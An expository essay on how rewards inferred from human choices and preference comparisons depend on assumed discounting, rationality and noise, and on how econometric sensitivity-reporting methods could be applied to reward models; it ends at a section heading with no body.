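# Reporting how much learned reward models depend on their behavioural assumptions

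## What a reward model assumes about the people it learns from

A reward model is a function, learned from human choices or demonstrations, that scores outcomes by how much people seem to want them. Companies use these scores to train language models, and roboticists use them for tasks that are easier to show than to describe in code. Because nobody can observe wants directly, fitting a reward model also requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's wants produce the choices in the data. Economists who estimate preferences from job moves or car purchases also need a behavioural model, and they have developed ways to report how far an estimate depends on it.

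Suppose a person can have a small benefit today or a larger one in a year, and takes the small one. Let today's benefit have a value of 10 and getting nothing a value of 0. If next year's rewards count for 0.9 of today's and the person never errs, the choice implies that they value the later benefit at 11.1 at most. If next year's rewards count for 0.5, the maximum is 20. Suppose instead that the same offer recurs and the person takes the small benefit seven times in ten. A common model of noisy choice then implies a single value, which is 10.2 if the person is patient (0.9) and 18.3 if they are impatient (0.5). If we assume that the patient person errs more often, the same choices imply a value of only 6.4, which means the person wants the "larger" benefit less than the small one.

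### Three rules for turning wants into choices

Economists and machine-learning researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A person in some state s takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for each action in each state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and so describes the person's behaviour completely. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted return

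r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later. (Economics papers often write β for this weight, a letter that machine-learning papers tend to use for rationality.) One more quantity does most of the work below. Q(s, a) is the return a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts this function to infer a reward function from observed sequences of actions. If f is the assumed function, g is the function that really produced the data, and R is the person's true reward function, then with enough data the learner settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies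 f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified, and R′ may differ from R even though f maps it to the observed policy.

Under **optimal choice**, the person always takes an action with the highest Q. Discounting enters through Q, and the person is assumed to be perfectly rational, with no noise. Suboptimal actions have probability zero, so even one observed action forces the analyst to reject every reward function under which it is suboptimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any data, because it makes all actions equally good.

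**Boltzmann choice** allows for slips and makes the costly ones rarer:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the rule approaches optimal choice. For any two actions the formula implies

log[P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

and the inference runs through this line. In the example, seven early choices in ten give log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 on the left. On the right, today's benefit has a Q of 10 and the later one a Q of γR, where R is now the unknown reward of the later benefit. Solving for it gives R = (10 − 0.85/β)/γ. The values 10.2 and 18.3 come from β = 1 with γ at 0.9 and 0.5, and the value 6.4 comes from β = 0.2 with γ at 0.9.

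The rationality parameter β matters here only because the example fixes today's benefit at 10. If no reward were fixed, doubling β and halving every reward would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the usual convention of setting the noise level to one and measuring rewards in those units. This convention is harmless for ranking outcomes, but it becomes a real assumption when comparing the strength of two people's wants or pooling people who differ in how carefully they choose.

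The **Bradley–Terry model** covers pairwise comparisons, the form in which most feedback on language models arrives:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is Boltzmann choice between two options with β set to one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They took r(A) to be the undiscounted sum of predicted rewards over the clip and trained a neural network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. They said in a footnote that the lack of discounting could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that explicit discounting, or inferring the person's own discount function, would also have been reasonable.

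Christiano and colleagues changed the noise by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people keep making some errors however large the difference between the clips. If raters prefer one clip 90% of the time, the plain formula implies a reward gap of 2.2 and the amended one a gap of 2.8. At 95%, the plain formula gives 2.9, while the amended formula gives infinity, because 95% is the most agreement it allows. Changing the shape of the noise has a smaller effect in this range. If the errors are normal rather than logistic, with the same variance, a 99% preference implies a gap of 4.2 instead of 4.6.

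For language models, the options A and B are whole responses to a prompt, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the resulting formula is the binary logit of economics. The formula has no discount factor, so when annotators prefer an answer that pleases now to one that would teach the user something useful later, the fitted score cannot show whether they are impatient or do not value the lesson. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, acknowledges a similar gap concerning rationality. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula without access to the type or degree of the teacher's irrationality, and warns that this could lead to poor inference.

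| Behavioural model | Rationality | Discounting | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Perfect | Inside Q | None |
| Boltzmann choice | β multiplies Q | Inside Q | Logistic in the gap between two Q values |
| Bradley–Terry | β usually set to one | Usually absent | Logistic in the gap between two scores |

### The same formula in economics

Structural estimation means estimating the parameters of an explicit economic model of behaviour, such as preferences or costs, from data. Reduced-form estimation summarises how people behaved without estimating their preferences. Structural estimation requires extra assumptions, but according to Low and Meghir (2017), in *The Use of Structural Models in Econometrics*, it identifies mechanisms and lets researchers analyse policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give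 the example of Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have varied little, so past data contain no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Economists estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions.

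Machine learning has a similar divide. Imitation learning copies a policy, while IRL tries to infer the reward behind it so that a machine can act sensibly in situations nobody has demonstrated. Researchers in both fields want the reward because it should still hold when circumstances change, but that is also when a wrong behavioural model does harm.

Dynamic discrete choice models are structural models of people who choose repeatedly from a short list of actions, such as keeping or replacing an ageing engine. They explain variation in behaviour without assuming that people make mistakes. In every period, each action has a shock ε(a) that the person sees but the analyst does not, and the person takes the action with the highest Q̃(s, a) + ε(a), where Q̃ is a version of Q that takes future shocks into account.

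The distribution of the shocks then settles the choice rule. Economists usually assume independent shocks from the Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme-value distribution, with a scale σ. Take σ = 1 and write xₐ for Q̃(s, a). Leaving aside a constant that shifts every action equally, the total value of action a falls below a level z with probability exp(−exp(xₐ − z)). The chance that all the actions fall below z is the product of these terms, which is exp(−exp(−z) Σ exp(xₐ)). So the best available value also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σ exp(xₐ), and the chance that a given action comes out best is its share of that sum. Restoring σ gives

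P(a | s) = exp(Q̃(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q̃(s, b)/σ)

which is the Boltzmann form with β = 1/σ. A person with large private shocks looks, from outside, like a person of low rationality.

Maximum-entropy IRL reaches the same formula by another road. Ziebart and colleagues began from the fact that many probability distributions over routes fit a set of demonstrations, in the sense of matching how often the demonstrator used each kind of road. They chose the one with the most entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond that match. In a setting where actions have certain outcomes, each path then has a probability proportional to exp(total reward of the path). Later versions describe a person who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this person and the economists' person are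 the same as far as data go. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has a weight of one, both models satisfy

Q̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[log Σ_b exp(Q̃(s′, b))]

where s′ is the next state. The equation has only one solution, so the same rewards and discount factor produce the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour.

The two models differ in how they interpret the noise. In the economic version, it consists of reasons the analyst cannot see, and overriding the person's choice would make the person worse off. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour at all. They also point out that Bayesian IRL, an early method that used plain Boltzmann choice, treats the noise as error.

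Plain Boltzmann choice also makes different predictions when a decision has several steps, because it uses Q where the other two models use Q̃. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places. One route splits off at the start, and the other two share a road before dividing. Plain Boltzmann choice gives the separate route a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter, because both turnings at the first junction are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The shared road leads to two routes, so its Q̃ is higher by log 2, which makes it exp(log 2) = 2 times as likely to be chosen as the separate route. In a one-off choice, all these models reduce to the logit, which is Bradley–Terry when there are two options.

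Because the two fields share a formula, the economists' reporting methods also work for reward models. An analyst in either field chooses a discount factor and a noise distribution in advance, then finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Re-estimating with another discount factor, or measuring how fast the estimate changes with the discount factor, means the same thing for a reward model as for a model of car buyers. But refitting a reward model under a dozen assumptions may take far more computation than refitting a regression. Rawat and Rust cite a model of route preferences for Google Maps that has 360 million parameters.

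### Four problems that look alike

An inferred reward can be untrustworthy for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

**Sampling error** is the amount by which an estimate would vary across fresh samples of the same kind. Suppose the seven-in-ten figure comes from 1,000 offers. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a 95% confidence interval for the value of the later benefit runs from about 10.0 to 10.3. More offers would narrow it. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to compute such intervals for flexible IRL models, which had mostly lacked them. Their method assumes the logit form of choice and a known discount factor, so the intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains under those assumptions.

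**Dependence on an assumption** is how much the estimate changes when the assumption changes and the data stay the same. In the same example, lowering γ to 0.5 moves the interval to 18.0–18.6. Each interval is about half a unit wide or less, but the two are about eight units apart. A reader who saw only one of them would badly misjudge how much the data had established, and a million more offers would not correct the error.

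**Lack of identification** means that even unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, are consistent with more than one value. The clearest case is a change to the reward that cancels out over time. For any function h of the state, subtracting h(s) from the reward when the person leaves state s and adding γh(s′) when they arrive in the next state s′ does not change their behaviour, although every individual reward may have changed. Rawat gives a small example in which an owner keeps or replaces an engine at low or high mileage. Rewards inferred from comparisons between the two actions are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, but every preference probability is still correct.

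Analysts usually deal with this lack of identification by adding assumptions. They may assume a known reward for one action in each state, for instance that a reader who gives up on a serialised novel receives zero from then on. The remaining rewards then have unique values, but those values depend on the assumption. Choices alone generally do not identify the discount factor either, so most studies assume a value for it. However, Van der Laan and colleagues show that, under the logit model with a known discount factor, the data identify the difference in value between two policies even where they do not identify the reward.

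**Poor predictive accuracy** means that the fitted model forecasts new choices badly. It is the easiest of the four to measure and the least informative about the others. Someone who chooses erratically is hard to predict even if the analyst knows exactly what that person wants. A model that predicts well from a wrong reward is more dangerous.

### Why held-out choices do not test the behavioural model

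Developers commonly check a reward model on choices they kept out of training. In the running example, one analyst assumes γ = 0.9 and infers a value of 10.2, while another assumes γ = 0.5 and infers 18.3. Both predict that the person will take the small benefit in 70% of new offers of the same kind, so they will score identically on any held-out set of such offers, however large. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a far more general result, that very different rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the observer can already predict it perfectly.

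The two analysts predict different choices when the offer changes. If the later benefit is two years away, the first expects the person to take the small benefit 85% of the time, and the second expects 99.6%. If both benefits are available today, the first expects the person to take the small one 46% of the time, and the second expects it about once in 4,000 offers. A system that acts on the inferred reward is likely to meet such changes, because it searches for outcomes that score well, and these may not resemble the ones in the data.

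The same thing happens in real data, but to a lesser degree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted maximum-entropy and plain Boltzmann models to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested them on 7,403 trips. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann model. Predicting the fastest route, without learning from the drivers, reached 72.4%. The difference between the two choice models was statistically significant, and it was clearer in the average log probability of the drivers' routes. This was −6.85 against −7.91, so the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route nearly three times the probability. Held-out scores can therefore help choose between behavioural models when their predictions differ on the available data, but not when a different reward function removes that difference.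 In an extreme case described by Rawat and Rust, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often people take it makes the model fit every observed frequency perfectly, but generally gets the true reward wrong.

A better test is to observe the same person in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust report a result that observing an agent in two environments determines its reward up to a constant, if the rules for how actions lead to new states differ enough between the two. They also cite work in which economists estimated a structural model on the control group of a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. For the person choosing between two benefits, offers at two different delays would be enough to distinguish the two analysts' accounts, provided that a single discount factor describes how the person weighs benefits at both delays.

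## How economists report sensitivity with robustness tables and local derivatives

Often the data don't include offers at two different delays, so the analyst must publish an estimate without knowing how patient the person is. Readers will disagree about the person's patience, and some will also doubt that people's errors follow a logistic curve. Few of them can refit the model to see how much a different assumption would change the estimate. Economists have worked out what to report beside an estimate so that these readers can still use it.

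### What a report is for

Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020), in *Transparency in Structural Research*, treat a report as a message to people who hold different assumptions. A researcher publishes an estimate of some quantity c, along with a few other statistics. Each reader has prior beliefs about c and about which assumptions hold, reads the report, and makes a best guess at c. The reader's loss is the square of the error in that guess. Before reading, the expected loss equals the variance of the reader's beliefs about c, and information reduces it. For a given reader, the transparency of the report is

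T = [Var(c) − E Var(c | report)] / [Var(c) − E Var(c | all the data)]

where every variance and expectation comes from the reader's own beliefs. If a reader starts with a variance of 4, expects the report to bring it down to 3, and expects the full data to bring it down to 1, then T is one third. At T = 1 the reader loses nothing by not having the data.

Their main example uses an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts a cause without (the researcher hopes) affecting the outcome in any other way. Suppose a researcher wants the effect c of a year of schooling, X, on the logarithm of wages, Y. Able people may both study longer and earn more, so a plain comparison would mislead. The researcher therefore uses Z, which marks people who grew up near a college:

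Y = cX + aZ + error

X = kZ + error

The researcher assumes that a = 0, meaning that living near a college affects wages only through schooling. In a large sample, the instrumental-variables estimate approaches c + a/k, which equals c if the assumption is right.

Suppose a reader thinks that growing up near a college raises wages directly by about 2%, because such towns have better jobs. The published estimate is 0.10, or roughly 10% more pay for each year of schooling. If proximity adds a quarter of a year of schooling, the bias is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08, so the reader should conclude that c is 0.02. If proximity adds a full year, the bias is 0.02 and c is 0.08. A reader who does not know k cannot tell these cases apart, however large the sample. If the researcher also reports the estimate of k, the reader can calculate the bias and subtract it. In the version that Andrews and colleagues analyse,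 which has normal errors with known variances, the two estimates contain all the information in the data about c and k, so transparency is exactly one for every reader, whatever they believe about a.

The data in this example do not determine the value of a. If a could be anything, c is not identified, but the report is still fully transparent. The same can hold for a learned reward. Readers may never agree on a discount factor, but a good report would let each of them find the reward implied by the one they assume.

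Transparency can also conflict with accuracy. In the 2025 lecture *Recent Developments in Econometrics for Transparency and Communication*, Andrews imagines an experiment measuring how often employers call back applicants who have been out of work for different lengths of time. Everyone agrees that the true callback rate falls with time out of work, but the observed rates don't fall steadily. Sorting them into descending order gives estimates that are closer to the truth on average. It also destroys information, because readers can sort the raw rates themselves but can't recover them from the sorted ones. Andrews knows of no study of this kind that published only the sorted rates, and takes this as a sign that researchers already write for readers who will draw their own conclusions.

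Readers also need to know what an assumption implies before they can sensibly doubt it. Andrews and colleagues make this point about the Gumbel distribution, which the logit assumes for its noise. Its graph is a single hump, similar to a normal curve, and hardly anyone could judge from the graph whether it describes real consumers. But the logit makes each option's probability its share of a sum, so if a car goes off the market, its buyers must move to the remaining cars in proportion to their existing shares, even if one of those cars is nearly identical to the discontinued model. A reader who learns this may decide that the assumption is stronger than it looked.

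### Robustness tables

Economists usually answer sceptical readers by re-estimating the model under a few named alternatives and printing the results side by side. In 1995 Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published a model of demand and pricing in the American car market, and reported the markups on a set of vehicles under six alternative models, each with a different cost or utility function. A reader who believes one of the six can use the estimates from that model.

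Robustness tables work when readers have few doubts and the researcher can guess them. They break down when readers hold many different assumptions, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three assumptions with five settings each require 125 estimations, so researchers choose a handful, and they may choose the wrong ones. In 2002, Gourinchas and Parker published a model of how American households save over their lives. They checked whether their results depended on the assumed variability of income and found that they barely did. They did not vary the interest rate, which later turned out to matter much more.

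An analyst could instead try a very large set of assumptions and report only the range of the estimates, as Edward Leamer proposed in the early 1980s. Such a range covers more assumptions than a table but can be less informative. In the first section's example of two benefits, three sets of assumptions about patience and error gave values of 10.2, 18.3 and 6.4 for the later benefit. If each value is labelled with its assumptions, readers can pick the one that fits their view. A reader who sees only the range from 6.4 to 18.3 cannot recover 10.2, even if they are sure the person is patient and careful. In an extreme case from Andrews and colleagues, the direct effect a in the instrumental-variables example may take any value. The estimates then range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and reporting that range has zero transparency, although the same data support a fully transparent report.

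### A matrix of derivatives

In a 2014 working paper, *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro proposed a way to cover assumptions the researcher has not thought of. The researcher reports the rate at which violations turn into errors in the estimate, and readers apply that rate to the violation they suspect. They published a revised version of the paper in 2017.

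Let θ be the list of parameters to estimate, with true value θ₀. For any θ the model predicts certain features of the data, and ĝ(θ) is the list of gaps between the observed features and the predicted ones. Economists call these gaps moments. A matrix W sets how heavily each gap counts. The estimate θ̂ is the value that minimises ĝ(θ)′Wĝ(θ), a weighted sum of squared gaps. The matrix G holds the slopes of the gaps, so that its entry in row j and column p is the rate at which gap j changes as parameter p rises. At the minimum the slope of the weighted sum is zero:

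G′Wĝ(θ̂) = 0

Close to the true value, the gaps change along approximately straight lines:

ĝ(θ̂) ≈ ĝ(θ₀) + G(θ̂ − θ₀)

Putting the second line into the first and solving for the error in the estimate gives

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ Λĝ(θ₀), with Λ = −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W

If the researcher's assumptions hold, the gaps at the true value average zero, and so does the estimate's error. If an assumption fails and the gaps average b instead, the estimate has a bias of approximately Λb. The formal proof assumes that the violation shrinks as the sample grows, so that it stays comparable in size to sampling error.

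The two-benefit example has one parameter, the value R of the later benefit, and one gap, the observed share of early choices minus the predicted share. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a share of 0.7, the gap rises by 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.189 for each unit of R, so Λ is −1/0.189 = −5.3. Suppose a reader thinks that in one of every hundred offers, the person chose the early benefit by mistake and meant to choose the later one. Then b is 0.01, the estimate is too low by 0.053, and the corrected value is 10.22 instead of 10.17. Recomputing the estimate from a share of 0.69 gives the same answer to two decimal places.

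Researchers need G and W anyway to calculate standard errors, so calculating Λ takes almost no extra work. The method also covers maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, with the slopes of the log-likelihood as the gaps. But the derivation requires that one value of θ fits best and that G′WG has an inverse. Large neural networks generally violate both conditions, and for a network with a billion weights, G′WG would have 10¹⁸ entries. A direct calculation is realistic for a reward with a modest number of parameters, or for a few parameters of a larger one while the rest stay fixed.

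A large entry in Λ does not by itself make a moment important, because the entries also depend on units. Measuring a gap in euros instead of dollars changes the corresponding entries, but not the bias a reader computes for any particular violation.

#### Charity, cars and saving

For example, in a field experiment on charitable giving, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door and estimated how unpleasant people find it to refuse. They put the social pressure from one charity at 14 cents for every dollar a gift falls short of $10, with a standard error of 8 cents. Their model treats a cluster of gifts at exactly $10 as evidence of pressure, but a reader might suspect that some people give $10 because they have a ten-dollar note at hand.

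Suppose 1% of households behave this way whenever they give. Among households that received a warning flyer, the model predicts that 4.51% give something and 0.56% give exactly $10. The violation therefore raises the share of $10 gifts by 0.01 × (0.0451 − 0.0056), or about 0.0004. Andrews and colleagues report a sensitivity of 7.455 for this moment, so it contributes 0.0029 to the bias. The contributions from all the moments add up to 0.008, which means the published estimate is about 5% too high. If one household in ten behaved this way, the bias would be 0.08, more than half of the estimate. According to Andrews's lecture, re-estimating the model for the 1% case gave similar results.

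The car model did worse. Its average markup, the part of the price above marginal cost, is 0.33 of the price. To estimate it, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes assumed that unobserved influences on a car's demand and cost are unrelated to the number and characteristics of the other models that its maker and rivals sell. This could fail if making many models lowers a firm's costs, or if buyers prefer a maker with a full range. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) used Λ to compute the effect of four such violations and, in an online appendix, re-estimated the whole model with each violation built in. The table shows both sets of results as corrected markups.

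| Suspected violation (1% of the average price per car removed) | Corrected markup, using Λ | Markup after re-estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one of the firm's own cars raises marginal cost | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Removing a rival's car raises marginal cost | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Removing one of the firm's own cars lowers willingness to pay | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Removing a rival's car lowers willingness to pay | 0.08 | 0.16 |

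In the second row the local formula moves the markup in the wrong direction, and the gap of 0.40 between the two results is more than five times its standard error. In the third row the two methods also disagree about direction, but the difference is within sampling error. The violations are probably too big for a straight-line approximation. Each additional rival car shifts marginal cost by one per cent of the average price, and the number of rival cars has a standard deviation of about 24 in these data, so a difference of one standard deviation shifts marginal cost by almost a quarter of the average price. The exercise establishes that the markup depends heavily on these assumptions, but it gives much less reason to trust Λ for the corrected figure.

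Gourinchas and Parker's model of saving is closer to learning rewards, because it estimates a discount factor from behaviour. The moments are average log consumption at each age from 26 to 65. Andrews and colleagues start from an annual discount factor of 0.957 and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.65. The sensitivity of the discount factor to consumption at age 26 is about 0.06, so a reader who thinks the data overstate consumption at that age by 1% would subtract 0.0006 from the discount factor.

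Larger doubts involve many ages at once. The model assumes that leisure does not affect what people get out of a dollar of spending, but other economists have found that people shop around more when they work less. Allowing for this raises risk aversion from 0.65 to 0.94. Young adults may also receive money from their parents that is missing from their recorded income. Allowing for that nearly doubles risk aversion, from 0.65 to 1.25, and lowers the discount factor from 0.957 to 0.947, which raises the implied annual discount rate from 4.5% to 5.6%. If part of recorded consumption is really a cost of going to work, the correction raises the discount factor to 0.965 and lowers risk aversion to 0.25. Readers can make all these corrections with the published sensitivities and some basic facts about income and consumption, without the data or the code.

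### Parameters fixed in advance

Λ measures sensitivity to the gaps between data and model. A reader of a reward model is more likely to object to a number that the analyst chose beforehand, such as a discount factor of 0.9 or a rationality parameter of one. Jørgensen (2021), in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, adds one step to handle this case. Let D be the matrix of slopes of the gaps with respect to the fixed parameters, holding the estimated ones constant. Changing a fixed parameter changes the gaps at rate D, and changes in the gaps move the estimates at rate Λ, so the estimates change at the rate

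S ≈ ΛD

The full formula has extra terms that involve second derivatives. These drop out when the model fits every moment exactly, and are small when the gaps that remain are nearly linear in the parameters. Calculating D takes two evaluations of the objective for each fixed parameter, with no re-estimation. (Lau's derivative for dynamic discrete choice models, which comes up later with estimates of the discount factor, serves a similar purpose.)

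In the two-benefit example, S for the discount factor is −11.3. The derivative therefore predicts that lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the estimated value of the later benefit by 1.13, to 11.3, close to the exact 11.4. For γ = 0.5 it predicts 14.7, well below the exact 18.3. In this example, a reader can use S alone to approximate the effect of a small change in γ, but would need a new estimate for a large one.

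Jørgensen tested the measure on his own version of the Gourinchas and Parker model. Of the six fixed parameters he examined, the interest rate had the largest effect on risk aversion, and the original robustness checks had left it out. When he raised it by 1% of its value and re-estimated the model, risk aversion fell by 0.95%. The quick formula predicted a fall of 1.37% and the full formula a fall of 0.69%. He calls the quick formula quite a good approximation, and it was right about which parameter matters and the direction of the effect, but it overstated the size by more than 40%. The quick calculation took 0.7 minutes, the full formula about three minutes more, and re-estimation 17 minutes. The time saved would be far greater for a model that takes days to fit.

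His baseline estimate of risk aversion was 1.86, compared with 0.65 in the run by Andrews and colleagues. The gap is larger than any correction they computed. Neither sensitivity measure would have revealed it, because it comes from differences between two implementations of the same model.

Researchers often care less about the parameters than about a conclusion, h, that depends on them. Let A be the rate at which h changes with a fixed parameter when the estimates are held constant, B the rate at which h changes with the estimates, and S the rate at which the estimates change with the fixed parameter. The total effect is then A + BS. Many researchers compute only A, by changing the fixed parameter in the finished model, and Jørgensen shows that this can mislead badly. His h was the difference between households' savings against bad years and their savings for retirement. With the estimates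 held constant, raising the interest rate by 1% of its value changed this difference by 1.0% at age 30. With re-estimation it changed by only 0.01%, because the other parameters adjusted to keep matching the observed consumption. So the division between the two motives is robust even though risk aversion is not. Builders of reward models can make the same mistake if they change the discount factor in the planner that uses a reward but keep the reward fixed, since a different discount factor would also have led to a different reward.

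### How much a few statistics explain

Some estimates come from a likelihood so complicated that readers have no idea what a violation would do to its slopes. They may still have views about simple descriptive statistics. Andrews and colleagues therefore ask how closely the estimate follows a short list of such statistics, ŝ, a measure they introduced in *On the Informativeness of Descriptive Statistics for Structural Estimates* (2020). In large samples many estimators satisfy

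ĉ ≈ constant + Λŝ + ν

where Λ now describes how the estimate responds to the statistics and ν is the part that has nothing to do with them. The informativeness of the statistics is

Δ = Var(Λŝ) / Var(ĉ) = 1 − Var(ν) / Var(ĉ)

which works like the R² of a regression. At Δ = 1 the statistics account for all the sampling variation in the estimate, and at Δ = 0 for none of it.

Andrews and colleagues use the example of Nathaniel Hendren's study of why insurers refuse to sell long-term-care cover to some people. Hendren estimated how much people privately know about their own risk, and used this to estimate a price ratio that determines when a market cannot exist. For the descriptive statistics, Andrews and colleagues took summaries of how people's stated chances of needing care relate to whether they later needed it. The informativeness of these statistics was 0.68.

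If a reader accepts the link the model implies between these statistics and the price ratio but doubts the rest, bias can enter only through ν. The authors limit the size of the possible violations relative to sampling error, which makes the largest possible bias proportional to the standard deviation of ν. Accepting the link therefore reduces the worst-case bias by only about 43%, to √(1 − 0.68) = √0.32, or about 0.57 of its former size, even though the statistics explain 68% of the variance. (*Transparency in Structural Research* gives √0.32 as 0.43, but that is the size of the reduction.) A high Δ is reassuring only to readers who trust the link between the statistics and the quantity of interest.

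### Data that would have reversed the conclusion

Many conclusions are qualitative, such as whether a merger helps or hurts consumers, or which of two things people want more. For these, Andrews and colleagues recommend reverse sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher looks for data or parameter values that would have led to the opposite conclusion. For instance, Goettler and Gordon estimated that competition from AMD made Intel innovate more slowly. They also gave parameter values at which their model implies that competition speeds up innovation, so the model's assumptions alone had not determined the result.

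A calculation by Alberto Abadie shows why this matters. Let p be the probability a reader assigns, before seeing the result, to the model producing a positive estimate. Learning that the estimate is positive can change the reader's probability for any claim about c by at most (1 − p)/p. If the reader was 95% sure the estimate would be positive, that limit is about five percentage points. Showing that plausible data could have produced a negative estimate lowers p, so a positive estimate can then change the reader's beliefs more.

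In the two-benefit example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, we can conclude that the person wants the later benefit more than the early one as long as they take the early one less than 73.1% of the time. They took it 70% of the time, so a fairly small difference in behaviour would have reversed the conclusion. The next section covers the breakdown point, which is how far an assumption must fail, with the data held fixed, before the conclusion fails.

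### When the violation is not small

The econometricians Stéphane Bonhomme, Christopher Taber and Elie Tamer were discussants of the transparency article. Tamer (2020), in *Discussion on "Transparency in Structural Research"*, praises the article and proposes a complement, which is to drop the most doubtful assumption altogether and report every parameter value that still fits the data. This approach does not rely on violations of the assumption being small.

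His first example is a logit. A yes-or-no choice depends on two features, each present or absent. The first adds 1 to the value of saying yes, the second adds an unknown amount w, and random noise is added to the total. The logit estimate of w is 0.5. With logistic noise, people say yes 50% of the time when neither feature is present, 62% with the second alone, 73% with the first alone and 82% with both. If the noise can instead follow any distribution, provided it is unrelated to the features, then any rising curve can link value to the chance of a yes, and the data determine only the order of the four cases. People say yes more often with the second feature alone than with neither, and less often than with the first alone, so w can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

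This result applies to reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula. The ranking of the four cases stays the same whatever the shape of the noise, but the size of the gaps between them comes largely from the logistic curve. Swapping the logistic curve for a normal one changes little, as the first section showed, so a table with only those two rows would make the results look much more certain than the data justify.

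Tamer's second example concerns trade between countries. Estimates in this field usually come with a confidence interval that assumes errors are equally variable for all pairs of countries. He recommends printing beneath it a second interval that allows the variability to differ. For the effect of legal systems on trade, the usual interval runs from 0.002 to 0.715 and the robust one from −0.242 to −0.009, so the sign changes. The two intervals do not overlap for any of the three variables he lists. As Tamer acknowledges, the drawback is that the researcher must again guess which assumption worries readers most.

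Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro had already acknowledged in the sensitivity paper that Λ is reliable only for small violations. They recommended re-estimating the model for any specific large violation, and presented Λ as a complement for violations nobody had thought to check. Noise in preference data can quickly exceed this limit. Allowing for 10% random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, raises the inferred reward gap to 2.8 at 90% agreement and to infinity at 95%. A derivative taken at the plain Bradley–Terry formula predicts only 2.6 and 3.9.

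The other two discussants have worked on related methods. In 2005, Taber, Joseph Altonji and Todd Elder used a more familiar check, dropping a suspect moment and re-estimating. According to Andrews and colleagues, the estimate then changes by approximately its sensitivity to that moment multiplied by the size of the moment's violation. A small change could therefore mean either that the moment is sound or that the estimate hardly depends on it. Bonhomme and Martin Weidner design estimators that are as robust as possible to any violation below a chosen size. An analyst who is unsure what size to choose can report results for several.

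Andrews recommends derivatives for readers who know which way they would adjust an assumption, since they can then correct the estimate themselves. He recommends bounds or robust estimates for readers who think an assumption is wrong but cannot say in which direction, and his example is relaxing the logit. By this rule, a report on a reward model should give a derivative and a few refits for the discount factor, because readers often have a definite alternative in mind. A range is more honest for logistic noise, since few people have a definite alternative to it.

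Economists now publish sensitivities fairly regularly. Andrews lists papers from 2020 to 2024 on monetary policy, Chinese research subsidies, risk-sharing between firms and workers, production networks and congestion charges. He also discusses where a reader can find an estimate of the suspected violation's size. Nunn and Wantchekon argued that the slave trade reduced trust in Africa, using an ethnic group's distance from the coast as an instrument for its exposure. A sceptic might think that living near the coast affects trust for other reasons. Outside Africa, where the slave trade cannot explain the pattern, the relation between trust and distance from the coast is small, and its sign mostly implies that the published estimate understates the effect. Preference data allow a similar check. If raters see the same two responses in both orders, the difference in their choices measures how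 much position alone matters, and an analyst can multiply this difference by Λ.

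## How wrong an assumption can be before a conclusion fails

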